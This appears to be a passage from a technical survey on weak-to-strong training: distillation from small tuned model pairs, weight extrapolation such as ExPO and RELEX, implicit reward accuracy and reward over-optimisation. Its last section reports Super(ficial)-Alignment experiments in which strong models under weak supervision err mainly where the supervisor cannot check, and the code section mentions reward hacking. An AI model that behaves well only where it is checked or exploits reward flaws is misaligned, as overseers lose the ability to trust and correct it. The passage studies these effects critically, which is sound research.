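Park and colleagues ran most of these methods on the same models and tasks, with 4B models trained with RL as teachers and 8B models as students. The tasks were AIME 2024, Knights & Knaves (working out who is lying) and string manipulation (rewriting a string according to rules). W2SR-P fine-tunes the large model on the small model's correct solutions, and S2L-PO mixes the small model's answers into the early stages of RL.

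| | Verifier | AIME 2024 | Knights & Knaves | Strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tuned model | – | 42.5% | 57.5% | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Large model before training | – | 25.6% | 11.0% | 3.0% | 13.2% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | No | 46.9% | 55.0% | 35.1% | 45.7% |
| Direct-OPD | No | 35.0% | 49.2% | 29.2% | 37.8% |
| W2S-OPD | No | 53.0% | 59.5% | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| GRPO, no small model | Yes | 46.6% | 54.2% | 35.5% | 45.4% |
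| W2SR-P | To select answers | 45.4% | 62.5% | 38.0% | 48.6% |
| S2L-PO | Yes | 60.5% | 63.4% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| OPRD | Yes | 66.9% | 73.3% | 42.2% | 60.8% |

The scores after training are averages over five checkpoints, from update 30 to update 150. This averaging favors methods that learn quickly and doesn't show each method's final performance. The large models also start out much weaker than their teachers, so none of these cases is strictly weak-to-strong, and imitation is a better strategy here than it was for R1-Distill-7B.

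OPRD outperforms Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD partly because it also gets information from the verifier. A fairer comparison is with GRPO, which uses the same verifier without a small pair. OPRD's large 15-point lead over GRPO is the best estimate of what the small pair adds. In another test, a small model that solved only 29% of the Knights & Knaves puzzles helped the 8B model reach about 88%.

Among the methods without a verifier, W2S-OPD beats plain imitation by 3.5 points, while Direct-OPD falls almost 8 points short of it. This gap is surprising because the two methods have nearly the same objective, and it probably comes from their settings. Park and colleagues used the values from the original papers and note that both methods are sensitive to the strength of the signal. Direct-OPD's cautious penalty suits a large model that is already better than its teacher, but may hold back one that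 is far behind. The comparison also doesn't test the strict case, so it is weak evidence against Direct-OPD there.

Park and colleagues also measured 101 features of writing style in the AIME answers, such as punctuation and connecting words. After plain distillation, the large model's style was closer to the small teacher's in all five categories of features. After OPRD, it was closer to that of the same large model trained with RL alone. When a verifier controls the training, the small pair seems to speed up learning without passing on much of its style.

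### Length bias in the policy shift

Tuning changes more than a model's ability to solve problems, and the log-ratio includes all of these changes. Response length is the clearest example. On Color Cube, a puzzle about tracking the colours of a rotated cube, RL made the small model's answers much shorter. The log-ratio then favoured short answers as well as good ones. OPRD quickly shortened the large model's answers and made strong early progress, but it stopped improving at 52.5%, lower than RL reached without a small model.

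Most of the shortening had happened early in the small model's training. Park and colleagues therefore used the small model's checkpoint from step 30 as $\pi_-$, instead of the original small model, so that the subtraction would cancel most of the change in length. Accuracy then rose to 89.5%. They report the same pattern on a second puzzle, Binary Matrix.

The bias can also work in the other direction. When training amplified only agreement between the small pair and the verifier, answers to mathematics and logic problems grew towards the length limit, and accuracy began to fall after an early rise. When training amplified only opposition, answers became shorter and accuracy dropped to almost zero. Suppose the verifier's gradient agrees with the small pair by +1 half the time and opposes it by −1 the other half. Amplifying only the agreement by 0.5 adds an average push of 0.25 in the small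 pair's direction, even though the verifier's gradient averages to zero in that direction. If both signals lean slightly towards longer answers, that push builds up over training.

Length may also explain part of the gains in mathematics. Park and colleagues found that longer answers can partly trigger Qwen3's reasoning mode even when it is switched off, which causes sudden jumps in score. This could be why plain distillation averaged 46.9% on AIME 2024, although its teacher scored only 42.5%. They repeated the mathematics experiments with Qwen3 base models, in which this effect is weaker, and OPRD still learned faster than the other methods. It also learned faster on three puzzles where training shortens answers, so longer answers cannot explain all of its gains.

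OPRD has a verifier to limit the damage if the small pair prefers long or short answers. Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD maximise the log-ratio itself, so the large model would learn that preference directly, with only the KL penalty to restrain it. Using a later checkpoint as $\pi_-$ could help here too, but developers seldom release intermediate checkpoints, and a later $\pi_-$ also removes from the log-ratio any useful skills the small model learned before that point.

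## Extrapolating a model's own weights

ExOPD takes a student past its tuned teacher by training it with a weight above 1 on the log-ratio. A cheaper way to go past a tuned model is to do arithmetic on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, later retitled *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. Their method, ExPO, takes a model's weights before preference tuning ($\theta_0$, usually an SFT checkpoint) and after it ($\theta_1$), and continues along the line between them:

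$$\theta_2=\theta_1+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

If tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, then $\alpha=0.5$ moves it further, to 0.53. The same $\alpha$ applies to every weight in the network.

ExPO doesn't use a smaller model, despite its paper's original title. The "weak" models are two checkpoints of one network, and the "strong" model is that network with its weights moved further. The difference $\theta_1-\theta_0$ contains one number for each weight, so a 7B model's difference can't be added directly to a 70B model, which has a different shape. A log-ratio can be applied across model sizes because models of any size assign probabilities to the same text. Because ExPO works on weights instead, it can't transfer tuning from a small model to a larger one, and any gain comes from the model's own tuning.

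The idea of extrapolating weights came from averaging them. Zheng and colleagues found that averaging the weights of the SFT and aligned checkpoints usually produces a model that scores between the two. They then treated the aligned model as the midway point between the SFT model and a better one, and looked for that better model by moving the aligned model's weights further away from the SFT model's.

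### Why going further can help

Let $\Omega(\theta)$ measure how well a model with weights $\theta$ satisfies people's preferences, and write $\Delta\theta$ for $\theta_1-\theta_0$. For a small step,

$$\Omega(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)\approx\Omega(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

The step helps if the last product is positive, meaning that quality is still rising at $\theta_1$ in the direction that tuning moved the weights. Zheng and colleagues think this is likely because quality generally rises during tuning, but quality can rise throughout tuning and still peak at $\theta_1$.

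Suppose quality along the line is $t(4-t)$, with the SFT model at $t=0$ and the aligned model at $t=1$. The aligned model scores 3. The score rises to 4 with $\alpha=1$, then falls back to 3 with $\alpha=2$ and to 0 with $\alpha=3$. The first-order formula gives 5, 7 and 9, so it correctly predicts an initial improvement but doesn't show where to stop. If the peak were at $t=1$, any extrapolation would lower quality.

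The KL penalty gives a better reason to expect room for improvement. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the pull of the reward exactly balances the pull of the penalty. Close to $\theta_0$, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$, where $F$ is a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights. The balance then gives

$$\nabla R(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta\approx\beta\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,$$

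where $R$ is the average reward. The right side is positive whenever tuning changed the model's probabilities, so the reward is still rising at $\theta_1$. But $R$ is the reward that tuning optimised. If it favours long answers, the same calculation predicts that extrapolation will make answers longer.

Log probabilities are roughly linear in the weights for small changes, so extrapolating by $\alpha$ approximates the tilted distribution at $w=1+\alpha$. The untuned checkpoint serves as both $\pi_L$ and $\pi_-$. Extrapolating is like tuning the model again with the penalty reduced from $\beta$ to $\beta/(1+\alpha)$.

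### Choosing how far to go

Zheng and colleagues tried four or five values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5 for each public model. Each extrapolated model answered the instructions in a development set, and a separate 7B reward model scored the answers. They kept the value with the highest average score. For a 7B model, the search needs one GPU with 24 GB of memory, which is far less hardware than training needs.

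This means ExPO needs no further training, but it does need extra supervision, because someone had to train the reward model on preferences. The search uses that supervision only to choose $\alpha$ from a short list. To check whether the development set gave ExPO an unfair advantage, Zheng and colleagues also trained the ordinary DPO models on its 1,000 labelled comparisons. For a model tuned on a fifth of the preference data, this raised the reward score from 4.37 to 4.46, while ExPO raised it to 6.08. ExPO's score is somewhat inflated because the search chose $\alpha$ using the same reward model and the same instructions. They did not test other uses of the reward model, such as having it pick the best of several answers.

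For seven of the twelve public models, the best $\alpha$ was 0.5, the largest value tried, so a larger $\alpha$ might have improved those models further.

### Results on twelve open models

The twelve models had between 1.8 and 70 billion parameters. Their developers had tuned them with DPO or RL and had also released the SFT checkpoints. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0. These are half of them:

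| | Raw win rate | With ExPO | Length-controlled | With ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-beta | 10.2% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| starling-7b-beta | 26.6% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| llama3-8b-iter | 29.2% | 32.7% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| internlm2-7b | 20.5% | 28.1% | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| internlm2-20b | 36.1% | 46.2% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 15.4% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 25.7% |

Correcting for answer length reduced the gain for all twelve models. The average gain fell from 4.4 points to 2.1, so about half of the apparent improvement is associated with answer length. The largest raw gain, 10.1 points for internlm2-20b, fell to 2.4. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, eight of the models gained 0.13 points or less.

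Zheng and colleagues report that average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly, but arithmetic scores changed much more. On GSM8K, six models improved and six got worse. Llama3-8b-iter, the strongest of the twelve on the length-controlled measure, fell from 67.3% to 59.6%, and tulu-2-dpo-70b fell from 62.6% to 59.4%. Zephyr-7b-beta rose from 11.4% to 27.3% with $\alpha$ at only 0.1. A step that small is unlikely to have improved its arithmetic ability, and may instead have changed how it laid out its answers. TruthfulQA scores rose for all twelve models, by between 0.1 and 4.7 points.

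### Less data and a longer step

In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues tuned the same 7B SFT model on different shares of the UltraFeedback preference data, then applied ExPO to each resulting model. The SFT model's length-controlled win rate was 8.7%.

| Preference data | DPO | DPO, then ExPO | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 25 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 8 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 2.5 |
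| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 0.3 |

DPO on a fifth of the data, followed by ExPO, beat DPO alone on all the data by four points. A fairer comparison applies ExPO to both models. The model trained on all the data then scored 20.2%, and the 1.1-point gap between the two could easily be chance. The experiment still suggests that a short tuning run can move the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

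Even an $\alpha$ of 25, which seems too large, may meet the condition that the step be small. Training on 5% of the data takes only about 24 updates, so 26 times the resulting change may still be a modest distance.

Training on the same fifth of the data with a higher learning rate or more passes raised the reward score less than ExPO did, and it left less for ExPO to gain afterwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that longer training teaches the model shortcuts, especially that longer answers are preferred. The preferred responses in the dataset average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. For the model tuned on 40% of the data, even a very small $\alpha$ made answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. The highest rewards usually came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens.

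Stopping early doesn't always avoid this problem. In the Color Cube experiment with OPRD, most of the change in answer length happened early in the small model's training.

### Pairs of checkpoints that don't work

ExPO needs a $\theta_1$ that started from $\theta_0$ and then trained on preferences. Zheng and colleagues tried four other kinds of pair:

- From a Mistral base model to its instruction-tuned version, extrapolation lowered the reward score. They suggest that this stage teaches a model to follow instructions without directly optimising for preferences.
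- Two instruction-tuned Mistral models with different base models gave a model that broke down.
- Two versions of OpenChat, which share a base model, brought no improvement.
- Two releases of Google's Gemma-7B, both tuned with RL, brought none either. Google hasn't disclosed whether they started from the same SFT checkpoint.

The later release in such a pair may well be better, but quality may peak somewhere on the line between the two and already be falling at $\theta_1$. Extrapolation also requires a matching SFT checkpoint, which rules out many well-known models. Zheng and colleagues couldn't test Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma or Qwen in the main experiment because the developers of those models had released only the final versions.

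### Extrapolating probabilities instead of weights

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) combines the same two checkpoints through their outputs, adding their logits during decoding. The untuned checkpoint again serves as both $\pi_L$ and $\pi_-$. If tuning used a KL penalty of $\beta$, a guidance strength of $w$ approximates the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/w$. A user can therefore search for the best penalty without tuning a separate model for each value, as is normally required.

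ExPO with $\alpha=w-1$ gives nearly the same model as extrapolating the outputs by a factor of $w$ when tuning changed little, but the results diverge as the weights move farther. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by two weights, and tuning moves both from 1 to 1.1. For an input of 1, this raises the output from 1 to 1.21. At $w=3$, extrapolating the weights gives $1.3^2=1.69$, and extrapolating the output gives 1.63. At $w=11$, the results are 4.41 and 3.31.

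Extrapolating outputs lets a user change the strength for each response, but both checkpoints must run. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that this roughly doubles decoding time and memory. It avoids this by training a model to match the combined distribution, much as ExOPD does. ExPO produces a single ordinary model without training, but each new $\alpha$ requires a new set of weights.

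### Reinforcement learning in a nearly straight line

Several studies from 2026 try to skip most of the training in RL on problems with checkable answers by using extrapolation. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path through training and measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. The median $R^2$ was above 0.7 in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained with three RL algorithms. The log probabilities of individual tokens were about as linear. In an SFT run, the median for weights was only 0.43.

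Wang and colleagues attribute the straight path to noise. RL rewards or penalises a whole answer, so good steps in a wrong answer become less likely and bad steps in a right one become more likely. Over many updates these errors cancel, leaving a steady push towards the patterns that succeed most often. Adding artificial noise to SFT raised its median $R^2$ to 0.57–0.58, which fits this explanation.

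If the path is straight, two early checkpoints should predict a later one. Extending the line through the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300 improved accuracy on AIME 2024 up to about step 900, but accuracy fell beyond that. This is the same inverted U as in the example with $t(4-t)$. The slope estimated from two checkpoints has some error, and its effect grows with distance. Raising the learning rate does not have the same effect as extrapolating, because it amplifies the noise in every update. A tenfold increase cut AIME 2024 accuracy from 42% to 32%.

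To limit the error, Wang and colleagues alternated short stretches of RL with extrapolation. With cycles of 20 RL updates and 100 extrapolated ones, the model reached 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 RL updates, while ordinary training needed 1,100. This is their headline speedup of 6.1 times. To reach 40%, they used a more cautious schedule, and the speedup was only 1.6 times.

### Following one direction per weight matrix

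Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise differently in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*. Their method, RELEX, uses every early checkpoint instead of two:

1. A short RL run, typically 75 or 100 steps out of a planned 500, saves a checkpoint at every step.
2. For each weight matrix, the program subtracts the starting weights from every checkpoint and finds the single direction that best accounts for all the differences. This is a rank-1 approximation of the path.
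3. It measures how far each checkpoint has moved in that direction and fits a straight line to these distances.
4. It extends the line to the target step and moves the starting weights that far.

Wei and colleagues compared RELEX with other forms of extrapolation, all using 15% to 20% of the training steps. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
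|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 48.2% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| All 500 steps of RL | 71.5% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| ExPO | 67.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| Outputs, from two checkpoints | 64.9% | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| Weights, from two checkpoints | 70.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| RELEX | 71.6% | 85.6% | 87.4% |

Extrapolating weights beat extrapolating outputs on all three models, by an average of 3.0 to 3.6 points across six mathematics benchmarks. One possible reason is that extrapolating outputs from step 75 to step 500 along a line that starts at step 0 requires a guidance strength of nearly 7, and ratios between small probabilities become unreliable at that strength.

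Wang and colleagues had better results extrapolating outputs, which beat ordinary RL on all four benchmarks and raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 41.9% to 44.6%. They suggest that this method continues the early improvement while avoiding the damage that late RL training can do. The largest relative gain, on programming problems, is doubtful because ordinary RL scored only 17.9% there, compared with 27% to 29% in their other experiments. The two studies extrapolated from different training runs, so neither shows which approach is better in general.

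RELEX matches RL's accuracy, but the weights it predicts differ from those RL produces. Wei and colleagues compared the predicted and real weight changes for the 1.5B model. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, fell from 0.72 at step 100 to 0.35 at step 500. By then, the predicted change was 2.7 times as long as the real one. The step 500 figures suggest that RELEX still moved about 95% of the right distance in the true direction ($0.35\times2.7$), but also moved much farther in other directions, which did little harm at that point.

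Extrapolating further can leave the model far worse than it was before RL. With 50 observed steps, the 8B model scored 86.2% when extrapolated to step 400, 57.4% at step 750 and 22.7% at step 1,000, the last far below its score before RL. With 125 observed steps, it still scored 85.6% at step 1,000. For the 4B model, however, observing 125 steps gave the worst result at step 1,000, 50.9%. The best observation window therefore has to be found by testing. The main comparison used whichever of four windows scored highest for each model at step 500, so it probably overstates what a user would get without such a search.

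Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) dispute that parameters change linearly in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*. They fitted lines to the first ten checkpoints of a run and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, $R^2$ was below zero, meaning the line predicted worse than a constant would have. This doesn't directly contradict the high $R^2$ values that Wang and colleagues found, because a line can fit a whole run well and still forecast the next stretch badly. Parameters also move little over five checkpoints, which leaves little variation for a line to explain. Chen and colleagues instead train a small predictor to follow curved paths, and report saving about 37.5% of the computation.

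### Moving along a trade-off in code

ExPO assumes that the direction of tuning is a direction of improvement. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) extrapolate in a direction that mostly exchanges one kind of failure for another. They used RL to train models on competitive programming from the same SFT checkpoint, with rewards of different strictness. A loose reward used only small tests, which a slow program can pass. The strict reward used the full set, including inputs large enough that only an efficient program finishes within the time limit.

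On hard problems, models trained with the strict reward wrote fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues then varied the weights along a line through a loose model ($\alpha=0$) and a strict one ($\alpha=1$). For a 32B model that could run Python while reasoning, the solve rate stayed nearly flat from $\alpha=-0.5$ to $1.5$. As $\alpha$ increased, time and memory failures fell and wrong answers rose, even below 0 and above 1. At more extreme values, many answers ran out of tokens and the solve rate dropped. The usable range was narrower for a 7B model.

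Neither model in this pair started from the other, but the pair works, unlike the pairs that failed with ExPO. The two runs shared a starting point and differed only in how strict the reward was, so the difference between their weights mostly reflects that change. The researchers propose using such pairs against reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its reward. A developer would train one model with a reward that encourages the bad behaviour, then move the strict model's weights away from that model's weights.

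Going past the strict model did make programs faster. On the 141 problems that both models solved, programs from the model at $\alpha=2$ ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's. On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast. The solve rate stayed flat, but the models solved different problems at different values of $\alpha$. Of the hard problems, 47% were solved at some values and not at others, so sampling answers from several points on the line solved slightly more of them than sampling the same number from the best single model.

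## How far the small model's reward can be trusted on a stronger model's text

Most of the methods described so far use small models to judge text that a stronger model wrote. In the strict case, some of that text is better than anything the small models could write. Their judgement comes from tuning on other responses, so it may be unreliable on this better text.

### Where the preferences came from

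The guides in the main search experiments were small, but their preferences did not come from a weak model. Zephyr-7b-beta and the Tulu guide learned from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 chose between the responses, and a GPT-4 model also judged the results. The controlled experiment with ExPO used the same dataset and judge. Before steering, even the best model that Zhou and colleagues steered lost most of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, so the preferences came from a model related to a much stronger one.

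The two reward models that Zhou and colleagues used as extra judges don't settle how much of the gain on AlpacaEval reflects GPT-4's particular preferences, because both have ties to datasets that GPT-4 labelled. UltraRM-13b comes from the UltraFeedback project, and Starling-RM-34B comes from the team behind Nectar. The experiments with GPT-2 guides didn't involve GPT-4, but the labeller and the judge were again the same.

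Some evidence suggests that these guides learn more than GPT-4's preferences. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tuned Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with DPO. Its log-ratio matched people's choices in Chatbot Arena 71.1% of the time, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4's choices in Nectar.

A cleaner test would use labels from people, or from a model weaker than the large one, and a judge with no connection to those labels. It could also compare two guides that differ only in who labelled their training data. If the GPT-4-labelled guide did better under a GPT-4 judge but not under human judges, its advantage would come from having learned GPT-4's preferences. The mathematics experiments by Feng and colleagues avoid this problem because the answers can be checked, but they don't measure human preferences.

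### Ranking unfamiliar responses

Lin and colleagues compared the implicit reward of DPO models with explicit reward models, which are language models with an extra layer that outputs a score. They trained both on the same preference dataset and measured how often each gave the preferred response a higher score, which guessing would do 50% of the time. They tested first on held-out pairs from that dataset, then on about five other datasets.

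| Model and training data | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-7B, UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B, Helpful-Harmless | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |

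The third row is the closest to the Zephyr guide, because its Mistral model is the untuned model in the Zephyr pair. Its implicit reward lost about 15 points of accuracy on other datasets. Some of that loss is unavoidable because labellers have different preferences, and the explicit reward also lost 12 points. Lin and colleagues report that the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons on unfamiliar data, by 3 points on average.

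One of their tests closely resembles the weak-to-strong case. They kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, and GPT-4 labelled the pairs. Gemma-2B's implicit reward was again less accurate than an explicit reward model of the same size.

Lower accuracy also made the reward less useful for training. In another experiment, Gemma-2B wrote eight responses to each prompt, then trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones under either the explicit or the implicit reward. After two rounds, its length-controlled win rate had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

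An accuracy of 66% is still useful. If the reward and the true quality are jointly normal, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so picking the highest-reward response of four gives about half the improvement that a perfect judge would. The accuracy is probably lower in practice, because four responses from one large model tend to be closer in quality than the pairs in a preference dataset.

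Zhou and colleagues' best-of-N results allow a more direct check, because there the small pair only has to rank the large model's complete answers. The table shows how much the score changed when the pair picked one of four answers, with the Zephyr pair first and the Tulu pair second:

| | UltraRM score, unguided | Change, UltraRM | Change, Starling-RM | Change, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
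| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 0.77 | +0.25 / +0.43 | +0.10 / +0.23 | +3.6 / +2.6 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 1.90 | +0.16 / +0.24 | +0.07 / +0.13 | +1.4 / +0.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 3.83 | +0.04 / +0.04 | 0.00 / +0.01 | +2.2 / +1.5 |

The benefit, as measured by both reward models, shrinks as the large model gets better and almost disappears for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Trouble telling good answers apart in the 7B pair would explain this, but GPT-4 Turbo still preferred the selected answers. Zhou and colleagues also sampled from the Llama-3 models with more conservative settings, so the four answers may have been more alike, and the reward models may also have trouble scoring very good answers.

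### Why rewording can mislead the log-ratio

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward ranked 64.6% of held-out pairs correctly and the explicit reward ranked 75.2% correctly. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses, accuracy fell to 60.2% for the implicit reward and 66.5% for the explicit reward.

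They trace the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. An explicit reward model computes its score from its internal representation of the response, so raising one response's score also tends to raise the scores of others with a similar meaning. An implicit reward rises only when the tuned model gives the exact tokens more probability, which takes probability from other tokens, including synonyms.

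Suppose a model answers a question with one of four words, and tuning teaches it to prefer "Yes" to "No" by raising one logit by 1 and lowering the other by 1:

| | Yes | Certainly | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After tuning | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Log-ratio | +0.67 | −0.33 | −1.33 | −0.33 |

"Certainly" means the same as "Yes" here, but its log-ratio is now negative and no higher than that of "Never". Razin and colleagues prove that when answers are one token long and training leaves the internal representations fixed, the implicit reward ranks unseen words no better than chance, while an explicit reward can still rank them correctly.

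A real model's implicit reward can rank answers worse than chance. In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was only 2% accurate, so it almost always preferred the answer that disagreed.

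A stronger model is likely to express familiar ideas in unfamiliar words, and the implicit reward does badly on such text. Razin and colleagues found that the problem remained when they left out the untuned model and used only the tuned model's log probability as the reward. GenARM's reward is also a log probability, so it probably has the same weakness.

Results are less consistent when the subject changes between training and testing. In tests on mathematics and code by Razin and colleagues, models trained on UltraFeedback were more accurate with the implicit reward than with the explicit one, at 72.0% against 62.1%. Lin and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma-2B on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, where the implicit reward scored 71.7% and the explicit one 83.0%. The implicit reward was also less accurate when they trained on summaries of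 Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles.

### Judging answers the small model could not write

A model can in principle judge answers that it cannot produce. Razin and colleagues demonstrate this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of a correct route and an incorrect one. Its implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, although the model generated no correct routes.

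The log-ratio depends on how much tuning changed an answer's probability, not on how large that probability is, so a small model can give a positive reward to a correct answer it would almost never write. For example, if tuning raises the answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, its log-ratio is +2.3.

This result removes one objection to using small guides on a stronger model's text. But the experiment's training data contained correct routes, so the model learned from the kind of example it later had to judge. A pair of small models that scores a stronger model's essays may have seen no essays that good. Feng and colleagues suspect that log-ratios are unreliable late in long mathematical solutions, which may be a related problem.

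### Optimising too hard against an imperfect reward

A reward that ranks most pairs correctly can still fail when optimised hard, because a stronger search also finds more responses that the reward overrates. In practice, more optimisation often makes the responses worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. If the reward's errors were simple random noise, more optimisation would bring smaller gains than expected but would never make the responses worse.

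Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward models fail when a language model is optimised against them. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or RL. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

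With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early benefit and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Both are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty $\beta$ in preference tuning. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the score would peak at 1.25 when $d=2.5$ and return to zero at $d=5$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted their results with up to 60,000.

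Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. In RL, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all sizes, so the advantage of a larger proxy came from a smaller $\beta$. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

For weak-to-strong guidance, the most relevant experiment is one in which Gao and colleagues varied the size of the language model but kept the proxy at 12 million parameters. The 6B model seemed to exploit the weak reward no more than the 1.2B model did. It gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. This is encouraging, but they tested only two model sizes. They also trained the proxies on responses from the same kind of model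 that they optimised, whereas a public pair such as Zephyr's was not trained on text from the large model it steers.

Chunk-level search can apply more optimisation pressure than best-of-n sampling with the same number of candidates. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 0.6 for four candidates and 1.8 for 16. Picking the best of four candidates at each of ten successive chunks raises the divergence to 6.4, the same as picking the best of about 1,600 complete responses. This comparison is only rough, because Gao and colleagues warn that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods.

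The small pair's score doesn't show when to stop, as the Direct-OPD results and the length biases in ExPO and OPRD indicate. The KL penalty that Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD both rely on may not help much either. In Gao and colleagues' RL experiments, such a penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

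The small model may also have been over-optimised before it guides a larger one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. However, when Zhou and colleagues used RL to train two larger models on the GPT-2 pair's log-ratio, the models' true sentiment scores rose above the tuned GPT-2's 4.6, so a simple task leaves room for a good deal of optimisation.

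### A strong student with conflicting goals

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) raise the more worrying possibility that a strong model under weak supervision might behave well where its supervisor can check and badly where it can't. Their experiments follow the three steps of Burns and colleagues. The weak model trains on 4,000 correctly labelled pairs of harmless and harmful responses, then labels another 4,000.

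They trained the strong model in three settings:

- With no conflict, it trains only on the weak model's labels.
- With explicit conflict, the loss also pushes it towards the harmful response whenever it already prefers that response.
- With implicit conflict, it also trains on 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpfulness, a goal that can compete with harmlessness.

A test case counts as known to a model if the model, after training on correct labels, gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. The deception score is based on the cases that the strong model gets right without a conflict but wrong with one. It is the share of these cases that are known to the strong model but not to the weak one. If a conflict causes 200 new errors and 60 of them are on cases known only to the strong model, the score is 0.3.

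In reward modelling with GPT-2 and OPT models, all scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. The score rose with a stronger student and fell with a stronger supervisor. The pattern also appeared in preference tuning, including with Llama-3-70B as the student, and in a small honesty test where models had to decline unanswerable questions while also learning to be helpful.

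"Deception" is a strong word for this measure, which doesn't test for intent. Errors spread at random would also give a positive score, equal to the share of cases within the strong model's knowledge but not the weak model's. Yang and colleagues address this with results from using the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, where the deception score grew faster than that share as students became stronger. They conclude that stronger students are more prone to deceive.

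A simpler explanation is that weak supervision has little effect where the supervisor is unsure, so a competing goal easily overrides it. The paper's own example fits this explanation. For a request for ways to steal electricity, the strong model gave the harmless response a probability of 0.99 after training on correct labels. After training on the weak model's labels, it gave only 0.53, so it had barely learned to prefer the harmless response even before the conflicting goal lowered the probability to 0.30.

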